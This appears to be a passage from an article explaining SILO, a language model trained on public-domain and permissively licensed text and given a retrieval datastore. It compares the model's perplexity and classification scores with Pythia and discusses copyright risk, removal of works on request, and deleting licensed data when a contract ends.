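Adding a datastore to the model trained on public-domain text and material under software licences cut its average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0 on eight kinds of text that it had not trained on. This closed about 90% of the gap with Pythia, which scored 11.3. Perplexity on news fell from 23.3 to 8.0, well below Pythia's 12.0. Modern books improved least, from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with Pythia's 12.6. A simpler method, which finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt, closed only 27% of the average gap. The datastore also raised the model's average score on ten text-classification tasks from 57.0 to 71.1,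 about the same as Pythia's 70.8.

The comparison somewhat favors SILO. Each kind of test text had its own datastore of similar material, whereas a real service would not know in advance whether the next user wanted news or medical notes. Pythia also improves with a datastore, so web-trained models would keep some of their lead. The datastores are large, with up to a billion entries of 2,048 numbers each for a single kind of text.

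The larger problem is that a datastore of unlicensed novels contains copies of the novels. Min and colleagues argue that being able to credit sources and honour removal requests would strengthen a fair use defence, but they accept that some legal risk remains. SILO mainly offers an author who objects to any use of their work a reliable way to have it removed afterwards. The system can also reproduce stored passages, because it works by making the words that come next in those passages more likely.

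The design makes more sense for works that a developer has licensed for a limited time. If a newspaper's contract ends in December, a developer that kept its articles only in a datastore can delete them that day, and nothing from them remains in the model's weights. The model then predicts news as badly as it did before it had the articles.
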